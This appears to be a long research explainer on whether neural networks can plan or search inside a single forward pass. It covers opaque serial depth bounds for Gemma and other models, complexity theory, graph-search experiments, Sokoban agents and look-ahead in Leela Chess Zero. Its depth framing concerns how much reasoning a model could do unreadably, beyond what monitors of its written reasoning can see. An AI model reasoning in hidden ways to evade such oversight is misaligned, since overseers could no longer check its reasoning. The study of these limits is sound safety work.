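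Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use opaque serial depth to study how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the model's computation that does not pass through anything a person can read. An ordinary language model's tokens are readable, so the path ends whenever the model writes one. The model's opaque serial depth is therefore that of a single forward pass, however much reasoning it writes out. This depth also limits how many serial steps can go into choosing one token.

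### Counting gates in Gemma

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google with about 1 to 27 billion weights:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The bounds are for the longest text each model accepts, but length makes little difference. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text's length adds only eight steps.

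In 22 of the smallest model's 26 layers, attention reaches back at most 512 tokens. Each of these layers is 169 serial steps deep. Attention takes 71 steps, the small network after it takes 28, and adding their results to the running totals takes 2. The other 68 steps, about 40%, rescale the numbers between these operations to keep them in a workable range. This rescaling doesn't look like generating or comparing alternatives.

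Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, get an upper bound of only 1,954 for the same model. Their gates can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often do several consecutive operations. They also do much of the rescaling in parallel with other calculations. Both figures are valid upper bounds under their own rules, but figures from the two methods can't be compared.

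### Depth grows slowly with size

Sheffield and colleagues, who did this work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers the network keeps for each token), and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. The first term comes from four large sums in each layer, whose length depends on the width. The second term comes from attention, which adds up information from across the whole text. The 17 covers a shorter sum inside attention and some small operations.

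Take a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the network has a depth of 80 × 86 = 6,880. Doubling the width would add 320 steps, less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers would double the total. The same formula gives about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The other figure for Gemma is higher than 6,880 only because it follows different counting rules.

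Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models, whose weights anyone can download, closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, which are the weights a model uses for each token, so a model with 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the other trends hold, depth will double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

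Developers can also add weights without adding layers, as in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for such a model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Much of the gap comes from the number of layers, since the first model had 28 and Gemma has 48. They also used different text lengths, 512 tokens for the first model and the maximum length for Gemma.

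Some serial steps contribute little to search. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers, which adds about 200 steps per layer, or 12,200 over its 61 layers. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure, because a calculation this small, with no learned weights, cannot contain complex reasoning. They take the unusual depth of another open model, Kimi K3, more seriously because it comes from the part of the model that carries information along the text.

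### How deep is GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI has not published the depth of its models. But in early September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on X that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*). He was responding to reports that Astra runs part of its network several times before it writes a token (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

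Pachocki's statement gives only a ratio to GPT-4's depth, which isn't public either. Astra could still be much deeper than the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, and possibly shallower, in which case Astra might be two or three times as deep as they were. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper, also pointed out that OpenAI could have set the number of repetitions low for now and could easily raise it later. Pachocki's statement predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi calls the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

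### Why 6,880 gates are not 6,880 neural steps

Each of the 80-layer model's 6,880 steps does less than one of the brain's hundred steps a second. A model step is one gate, which does a single piece of arithmetic, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires. If a neuron only weighted 10,000 inputs, added them up and applied a threshold, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules would count 16 gates in a row: one for the weighting, 14 for the adding and one for the threshold. A hundred neural steps would then be 1,600 gates, and more if neurons do anything more complex.

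The count for a single network also depends heavily on what counts as one step. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, estimates that its forward pass takes about 400 serial operations. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives about 8,000, based on GPT-3's width of 12,288 and its limit of 2,048 tokens.

Unlike the hundred-step limit, circuit depth also doesn't account for time. A circuit has the same depth on a fast chip as on a slow one, so we can't tell from depth whether a network has more or less time to think than a person.

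### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study which problems a fixed number of layers can solve as the input grows. One class of these problems is TC⁰, named after threshold circuits. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" if enough of them are "yes". A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of these gates can solve it with the same number of layers for every input length, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. TC⁰ includes adding long lists of numbers, multiplying and sorting.

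In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its internal numbers have limited precision. A transformer layer only multiplies, adds up lists of numbers and applies a few standard functions. A fixed number of layers of threshold gates can do each of these operations, so a fixed number can also reproduce the whole transformer. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' two-input gates, but a fixed number with threshold gates.

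Theorists believe, but have not proved, that some fairly simple problems lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding whether a route connects two stations on a rail map of any size. Another is tracking the positions of five cups through a series of swaps of any length.

Search to a fixed planning depth can fit inside TC⁰. With *b* options per turn, a tree three moves deep has *b*³ end positions, which is a fixed power of *b*. Threshold circuits can find the largest of any number of scores in a fixed number of layers. If they can also work out the result of a move and score a position in a fixed number of layers, they can do the whole search. The theorem therefore does not rule out search in one forward pass. Search becomes difficult when the planning depth has to grow with the problem, because the number of positions then grows exponentially.

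### Covering more ground by doubling

A small increase in depth can let a transformer follow a much longer chain of lookups. Suppose a text lists every employee's boss, and the question is who is eight levels above Ana. Looking up one boss at a time takes eight steps. But attention works on all positions at once, so every employee's entry can receive the name of that person's boss in one round. In the second round, each entry copies the name its boss's entry just received, which is two levels up. Each entry then copies from the entry of the person it now names, reaching four levels up in the third round and eight in the fourth.

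In 2024, Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky studied a task called *k*-hop lookup, in which the network finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this *k* times. They proved that a transformer can do this with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), so 16 hops take 6 layers and 1,000 hops take 11. They also showed that transformers of limited width cannot do it with far fewer layers, assuming a widely accepted conjecture about parallel computers.

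The shortcut works because the text already contains every link. A chess player looking ahead along one line of play has no such list of links and has to work out each position from the one before. A network could use doubling on a line of play only if it had already represented many possible positions and the moves between them.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer can solve both the rail-map problem and the cup problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. On the rail map, the first round records which stations are directly linked. Each later round joins two known routes at a shared station, which doubles the distance covered. With 1,000 stations, ten doublings are enough, because no direct route needs more than 999 links. This simple method saves serial steps by doing a huge amount of work in parallel. In each round, it checks every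 pair of stations against every possible station in between, for a total of a billion combinations.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on a family of problems that includes the cups. The number of layers the networks needed closely matched the theory. This is useful evidence because a theorem can prove that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them.

### Planning when the result is uncertain

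Doubling seems to fail for planning when actions have uncertain results. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process, in which the planner chooses an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state by chance. The value of state *s* with *t* steps left is

*V*ₜ(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ₜ₋₁(*s*′)]

Here, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a*, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that it leads to state *s*′, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

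Suppose a safe action earns 5 points, while a risky one leads with equal chance to a state worth 12 points or one worth nothing. The risky action is worth 6 on average, so it is better. But the later state is worth 12 points only if the planner makes the best choice there. If the best choice earned only 8 points instead, the risky action would be worth 4 and the safe one would be better. The obvious method is therefore to work backwards, finding values for the last step first, then the step before, and so on.

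If the result of every action were certain, the planner could use doubling instead. The best eight-step route from A to B passes through some midpoint, so it consists of the best four-step route to that midpoint and the best four-step route from it. The planner can find both halves for every possible midpoint at the same time, then compare the midpoints. When chance is involved, the first half of a plan can end in many different states. The best first half depends on the values of those states, which the planner can't calculate until it has worked out the second half.

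In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that parallel computers can solve the version without chance very quickly. They also proved that the version with chance is "P-complete", which means that a very fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Most theorists doubt that such a general method exists, so they expect some planning problems to need many serial steps on any parallel computer of realistic size.

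Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a network of limited depth would therefore struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. This is reasonable for long plans with uncertain results, but a five-step plan needs only five rounds of the calculation above. With 1,000 states and 8 actions, each round takes 15 gates in sequence: 1 to multiply, 10 to add over the next states, 1 to add the reward and 3 to find the best action. If gate count were the only limit, a depth of 6,880 would allow 458 rounds. But the gates are arranged in 80 fixed layers, so if each round took a whole layer, the network could do at most 80 rounds. The network would also have to do the eight million multiplications in each round in parallel.

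### Depth, width and small searches

The results about TC⁰ and doubling describe inputs that grow without limit, and P-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Real networks have a maximum input length and may only need to solve small or easy problems. Starting from 1, 17 doublings reach 131,072. If each took four layers, they would take 68 in total, which fits in an 80-layer network. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts in circuit complexity about limits of this kind. They told him that a bound on depth has to be very low to rule out much.

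Depth limits how many steps can follow one another. A parallel search of the small game described earlier takes ten rounds. If each round took three layers, the search would take 30 layers, too many for Gemma 3 1B but well within the limit of an 80-layer model. At the same rate, a chess search three moves deep would take 19 rounds, or 57 layers, and one four moves deep would take 25 rounds, or 75 layers. A search five moves deep would take 93 layers, more than the 80 available. These counts assume that the search compares options two at a time and eliminates one from each pair. Attention can combine information from many positions at once, so a network might need fewer rounds.

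Width limits how many alternatives the network can work on at once. If the input were 1,000 tokens long and the network could evaluate one board per token, it would need 27 batches to score the 27,000 end positions of the three-move chess search. At three layers per batch, the scoring alone would take 81 layers, more than the network has. So a search that seems to need few enough serial steps to fit in the network's layers can still fail if the network can't evaluate enough alternatives in parallel.

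Pruning reduces the width that a search needs. A network that could recognise the three most promising moves at each turn would need to examine only 39 positions, as in the small game. People seem to do something similar when only a few good options come to mind. Neither limit therefore rules out a small search in one forward pass, but training may not produce one, because it favours networks that choose good moves, whether they compare alternatives or recognise the answer.

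## Do networks trained on search problems learn to search?

Researchers can use small puzzles to test whether training produces search, because they control every training example and can trace much of what happens inside a small network. In some of these puzzles, the network must find a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. Another is a game about pushing boxes.

### One choice at the centre of a star

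Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle with only one real choice. In a path-star graph, several arms leave a central node, and the network has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
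- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The network receives the arms as nine separate links in random order, for example 2–7, 4–5, 9–1, 4–8, 10–6, 1–3, 8–2, 4–9, 5–10. It also receives the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The numbers are random labels that change from graph to graph, so remembering earlier answers doesn't help.

The difficult part is the first step after 4, which could be 8, 9 or 5. A network could search by following all three arms outwards and picking the one that ends at 7. But working backwards from 7 is easier. Only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8, so the first step is 8. This method never reaches a fork, so a network could solve the puzzle perfectly without searching.

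Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 of these graphs. The networks learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth with five.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the usual way of training language models. When a network learns to predict a token, it receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. To predict the 2 in the example, it already has 4 and 8, so it only has to find the link that starts with 8. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. To check for the shortcut, they gave the trained networks a random first step. The networks almost always followed that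 arm to its end, whether or not it held the goal.

Once a network has learned this shortcut, it can learn to trace a whole arm only from the first step, and it gets that step right only if every part of the tracing works. Suppose tracing takes four operations and the network could use any of ten for each. There are then 10,000 combinations, and a combination with three correct operations does no better than one with none, so training can't improve the tracing gradually.

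Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the networks had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, they learned it easily, because every step was then a single look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the earlier tokens of the answer with meaningless ones, so that the shortcut no longer worked. This helped only on some of the easier graphs. In one of the successful cases, the network learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards.

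### What the fixes reveal about the cause

Frydenlund found that networks also failed when they had to predict only the first step and so had no chance to learn the shortcut. The shortcut therefore hinders learning indirectly, by using up training examples that could have taught the network the intermediate steps.

The random order of the links matters too. When Frydenlund listed each arm's links together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph, the networks learned the task in every trial. He also proved that a transformer language model can represent a solution for links in random order, so the original failure came from training rather than from a limit on what the network can compute.

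Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then trained ordinary language-model transformers to learn the task with random links. In one version, the goal could be any node on an arm rather than always the last. In the example above, if the goal is 8, the first step is the goal itself. If the goal is 2, the network has to go back one link, and if the goal is 7, it has to go back two. The easy cases teach the network a step it can reuse in harder ones. Mixing arms of different lengths, hiding some earlier nodes of the answer and training on branching trees also worked, and Frydenlund argues that all these changes helped for the same reason. Some of them leave the shortcut available.

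These fixes worked only on small graphs, and he tested just two to five arms with up to 15 nodes each. He also asked networks to match each arm's first node with its last before writing the path. They found both sets of nodes but learned to match them in only 4 of 80 trials. Matching doesn't require a choice between arms, so the main difficulty seems to be joining links into a path. The path-star failure is therefore weak evidence that transformers can't compare alternatives.

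Small differences in set-up also change the results. Other researchers had found that varying the goal didn't help, but when Frydenlund repeated the experiment with the original settings, 3 of 20 trials succeeded. A study with only a few trials could easily have missed the effect. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some studies generate new graphs throughout training, which makes the task easier than it is with a fixed set of 200,000 graphs.

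Several researchers have instead changed what the network has to predict. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained networks to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear. This was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms of length five. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that a two-layer transformer trained to predict two tokens at a time worked backwards from the goal. An eight-layer network showed the same pattern on graphs with five arms. At least in these networks, better training produced look-ahead along one path rather than a comparison of the arms.

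*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that networks can also succeed when every example comes from one fixed graph, which they store in their weights instead of reading from the prompt.

### Searching from every node at once

A harder puzzle has forks in both directions, so there is no longer a single path to follow back from the goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a list of one-way links between nodes, a start and a goal, and asked only for the next node on a path to the goal.

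The choice of training graphs strongly affected how well the network learned to search. In graphs with random links, the network usually had to look only one or two steps ahead to tell which branch was right. A network trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead, although some of its training graphs had required this. The researchers therefore made a training set in which short and long distances were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. After training on 883 million of these examples, a network with only six layers was almost perfect on every kind of test graph, with up to 41 nodes. Another network, trained on distances of up to 12 steps, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

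To find out how the network did this, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then worked out what information the important weights carried. They concluded that the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer enlarges these sets by merging them.

Suppose a path runs from A to I through B, C, D, E, F, G and H. At first, each node's set contains only its direct neighbour, so A's set reaches B. Merging A's set with B's extends it to C. By this time C's set reaches E, so the next merge extends A's set to E. E's set now reaches I, so a third merge extends A's set to I, eight steps away. This is the same doubling as in the earlier example of Ana's distant boss, except that a set can include nodes on many branches. In practice, the network often merged smaller sets than it could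 have, so its reach did not double with every layer.

Path merging is the closest to search of the graph-solving methods here. If the start has three neighbours, the network can represent what each one leads to and choose one that leads to the goal. The evaluation is only a yes or no, but it depends on where each choice leads, and longer paths need more layers.

The evidence for the comparison itself is less complete. Saparov and colleagues counted an example as explained if they could follow a chain of merges from every node on the correct path to the output. They found such chains in almost all examples, but not in an untrained network. Because this check covers only the correct path, it doesn't show that the network also uses what it has computed about the other branches. A stronger test would add the goal to the set of a wrong neighbour and measure whether the network became more likely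 to choose that neighbour.

The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. For graphs with 31 nodes, networks with more parameters did not consistently need fewer examples. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but larger graphs were still hard to learn.

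Training on graphs that are too hard can cause such failures. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a network can tell if two nodes are connected in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this when no two connected nodes are more than 3^*L* links apart, or 27 links for three layers. If most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns the correct method. Graphs beyond the limit instead lead it to guess from how many links each node has. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact method.

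This probably doesn't explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks failed on larger graphs. Their six-layer network already had more layers than it needed for 41 nodes, and if each layer doubles the distance searched, two more layers could reach four times as far. Their results are better evidence that a network can fail to learn a search even when it has enough layers to perform it.

Training can also produce a different method. *Spectral Journey* (2025) found that a transformer trained on shortest paths relied on distances between its learned representations of the links, rather than extending a path layer by layer.

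### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) examined a simpler kind of graph in more detail. They trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 trees, each with 16 nodes. The network had to write the path from the tree's root (its top node) to one of its leaves (end nodes). It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

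If the path is 1 → 5 → 9 → 12 → 3, the network has to choose 5 over the root's other child when it is at the root. The first layer stores each link in a form the network can look up and copies the goal, 3, to the position where the network will write its answer. The second layer finds 12, the node above 3. The third finds 9 and the fourth finds 5, which is directly below the root, so the network writes 5. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. The network climbs one link per layer after the first, so six layers can climb at most five links.

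They tested this by replacing a layer's attention output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. If the layer only finds that node, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five links, the network kept almost all of its performance.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions in the text that it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them to the path from the goal. When the researchers replaced the activity at these positions, its predictions barely changed for paths of up to five links but changed considerably for longer ones.

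This main method is look-ahead, not search, because every node in a tree has only one node above it, so the route from the goal to the root has no alternatives to compare. Even when the network builds several partial paths, it uses them as pieces of one route.

The network's fallback for long paths is more like search. If the goal is still far away, a child of the current node can't be on the path unless it has children of its own, so the last two layers raise the scores of the children that do. This compares several options by what lies beyond them, but it looks only one step past each option and uses a very crude test.

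Ordinary next-token training worked here but failed on the path-star graph, which is also a tree, probably because these trees fork at many different heights. As the network writes a path, it has to choose at forks both near the goal and far from it. The forks near the goal give it easy cases that a path-star graph lacks. Frydenlund's success with training on branching trees supports this explanation.

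*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies networks that solve the same task by writing out steps instead of using extra layers. The networks first write the path from the goal to the root, then reverse it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The most closely studied agents learned only from rewards and were given no planning program or simulator of the game.

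These agents are recurrent, so they use the same layers repeatedly. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied runs its three layers three times before every move. It also keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue a computation beyond a single pass.

Bush and colleagues used probes on the agent's activity to predict, for each square of the grid, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several parts at once. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues report that the plan in a similar agent predicts actions about 50 steps ahead.

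More time improves the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a similar agent solved 4.7% more puzzles when it received the first view of the board ten times before it had to act. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent gained time on its own by walking in circles at the start of a puzzle, and that training rewarded this habit.

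Changing the agent's plans provides the strongest evidence that it uses them. Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route to the boxes. They altered the agent's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never enter, and they pointed it towards the long route. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route and solved the puzzle 90–99% of the time, compared with 28–34% after random changes of similar size. Using the same method to make the agent push a box along a longer route worked 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% after random changes.

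These experiments show that the plan affects what the agent does, but not that the agent chose the plan by comparing it with others. Routes for four different boxes are parts of a single plan, not rival plans. In some examples, the agent began with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This suggests that the agent evaluates plans, but it may have rejected the first and moved on to the next without comparing the two, as Klein's experts do. The researchers changed the plan directly but did not isolate a score for each route, which they would need to do to test for a comparison.

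| | Several alternatives? | An evaluation for each? | Does comparison affect the choice? | What grows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-star, ordinary training | All first steps get a similar probability | No sign of one | No sign of it | Error, with the number of arms |
| Path-star, backward reasoning | One path is enough | Not needed | No | Steps, with path length |
| Path merging | Probably | Whether it leads to the goal | Probably, but wrong branches not tested separately | Layers with distance, training failures with graph size |
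| Backward chaining in trees | Only in the fallback | Only whether a child is a leaf | Only in the fallback | Layers with distance |
| Sokoban agent | Yes, at least one after another | Suggested by examples | Plans affect moves, but comparison not isolated | Plan quality, with extra time |

Recurrence may not be necessary for planning in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of plans in an agent without recurrence, which had to compute each move in a single pass through its layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that recurrent agents played best with two to four layers, while agents without recurrence benefited from more. An agent that can spread its planning over several moves seems to need fewer layers.

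## Does a chess network compare lines of play in one pass?

The networks in the previous section learned small puzzles that researchers had designed to study search. Leela Chess Zero is a harder test because its developers trained it to win at chess, without aiming for any particular method. It is also unusually easy to study because each square of the board is a token, so researchers can look for traces of a future move on the square where the piece would land.

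In competition, Leela uses its network to guide a tree search. The studies in this section use the network without that search, so it chooses each move in a single forward pass. Jenner and colleagues report that a bot playing this way reached a rating above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on Lichess, an online chess site. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies a slightly larger version of the network, which was expected to be somewhat stronger. On Lichess, however, that version reached only 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. It sampled its first five moves instead of always playing the most probable one, which may explain part of the gap.

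*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, describes a transformer that, like Leela, plays well without search. It learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and plays at close to grandmaster level. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied solves chess puzzles about as well as this transformer.

Leela's 15 layers leave little room for a search. At the earlier estimate of three layers per round, they allow five rounds of parallel search, and even the small game with 39 positions needs ten. Leela also has only 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, so it can't lay out thousands of separate boards. If it searches in one pass, it must either examine very few lines or do more in each layer than the estimate assumed.

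### One knight sacrifice, layer by layer

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where the best move is hard to find without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

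In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move, even though the knight does not move to that square.

They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that ruined the sacrifice in Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the weaker network's evaluation. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activity for one square in one layer with the activity from the changed board. In the early layers, the replacement had the largest effect on h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers, h4 became important, and in the late layers, g6 did.

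The other puzzles showed the same sequence. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

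Information about h4 has to reach g6 because Leela calculates a move's final score only from the squares where the move starts and ends. One attention head, labelled L12H12, seems to carry much of this information. Each layer has 24 heads that work in parallel, and each head has a number for every pair of squares that sets how much information flows from one to the other. Leela has about 1.5 million of these numbers. Jenner and colleagues set one of them to zero, the number in L12H12 for the flow from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in L12H12 to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

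Other heads, such as "rook heads", link squares that a particular type of piece could move between. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would be standing there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that Leela uses a piece's heads to work out what it could do after it arrives.

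The 92% accurate probe mentioned earlier supports the same conclusion. It identifies the third move's landing square when given the first move's, and it is most accurate after layer 12.

These results are good evidence that Leela uses information about a later move to choose the present one. They are weaker evidence of search, which would have to evaluate the opponent's replies, because a move's value depends on the best reply to it. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle, and patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. They suggest that the reply may have been too obvious.

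The puzzle selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so they may not hold for Leela's play in general.

### Two lines at once

Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines and reports that Leela looks up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' turns, which covers the player's next four moves. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and hardly any in others. For the seventh move, a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights.

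Cruz also tested positions with two promising lines. A position qualified only if Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with confidence how each line would continue. Neither line could end in checkmate, and the player's four moves across the two lines had to land on different squares. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met these conditions.

With the two lines labeled A and B, Leela often became more likely to choose A's first move when Cruz patched the square where B's third move would land. Patching the square for A's third move often made Leela less likely to choose A's first move. The head L12H12 also seemed to carry information back from the third move to the first within each line separately.

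Line A can become more likely even if its own evaluation doesn't improve, because the softmax formula makes all the probabilities add up to one. If both moves start at 50% and patching lowers B's score by 0.5, B falls to 38% and A rises to 62%, although A's score has not changed. The comparison here happens in the softmax, which is Leela's final step. If Leela works out each score from what the move leads to, that step compares evaluations in the way the third test requires.

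Cruz's experiment gives some evidence that Leela passes the first three tests. Leela seems to represent two lines, each first move depends on its own continuation, and weakening one line shifts the choice towards the other. But the results come from four groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles each, and Cruz measured changes in probability, which cannot show whether the score of the unpatched line stayed the same. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

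Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for separate lines of play in a newer and stronger version of Leela. They broke its activity into many simple features, such as one that marks the squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the distinct features across both lists.

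Lin and colleagues also removed features and measured how later features changed. In positions where Leela clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's list by an average of 67%, but those on the other move's list by only 2%. They conclude that Leela reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

The separation is real but is weak evidence of search, because Leela calculates each move's score from that move's own starting and landing squares. Two moves would therefore draw on partly different information even in a network that only recognised good moves. When the two moves started from the same square, the overlap roughly doubled, to 14%. One list also had little influence on the other, which suggests that Leela does little to compare these moves before the final step.

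One of Lin and colleagues' examples shows how unreliable the scores can be. White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. When they altered a feature so that Black's rook appeared to defend h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, so its score depends partly on whether the checkmate works. But removing a white pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. A search program that checked every move one step ahead would have chosen the checkmate with or without that pawn.

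### Finding the right move and dropping it

Leela can also rank the right move first partway through a forward pass and then output a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studied this with a logit lens, a method that skips the remaining layers and turns the activity in an intermediate layer directly into move probabilities. It used selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues to collect 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move ranks first in an earlier layer but not in the final output.

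Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had a similar but somewhat smaller effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In one mate-in-two puzzle, Leela gave the right first move a final probability of 5.8%. Setting the single number in L12H12 to zero reduced this to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting the move even though Leela did not choose it.

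A general preference for safe moves in the last layers seems to outweigh this support. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers changed Leela's activity in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. The change also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, but on a general set of puzzles the gains were larger than the losses.

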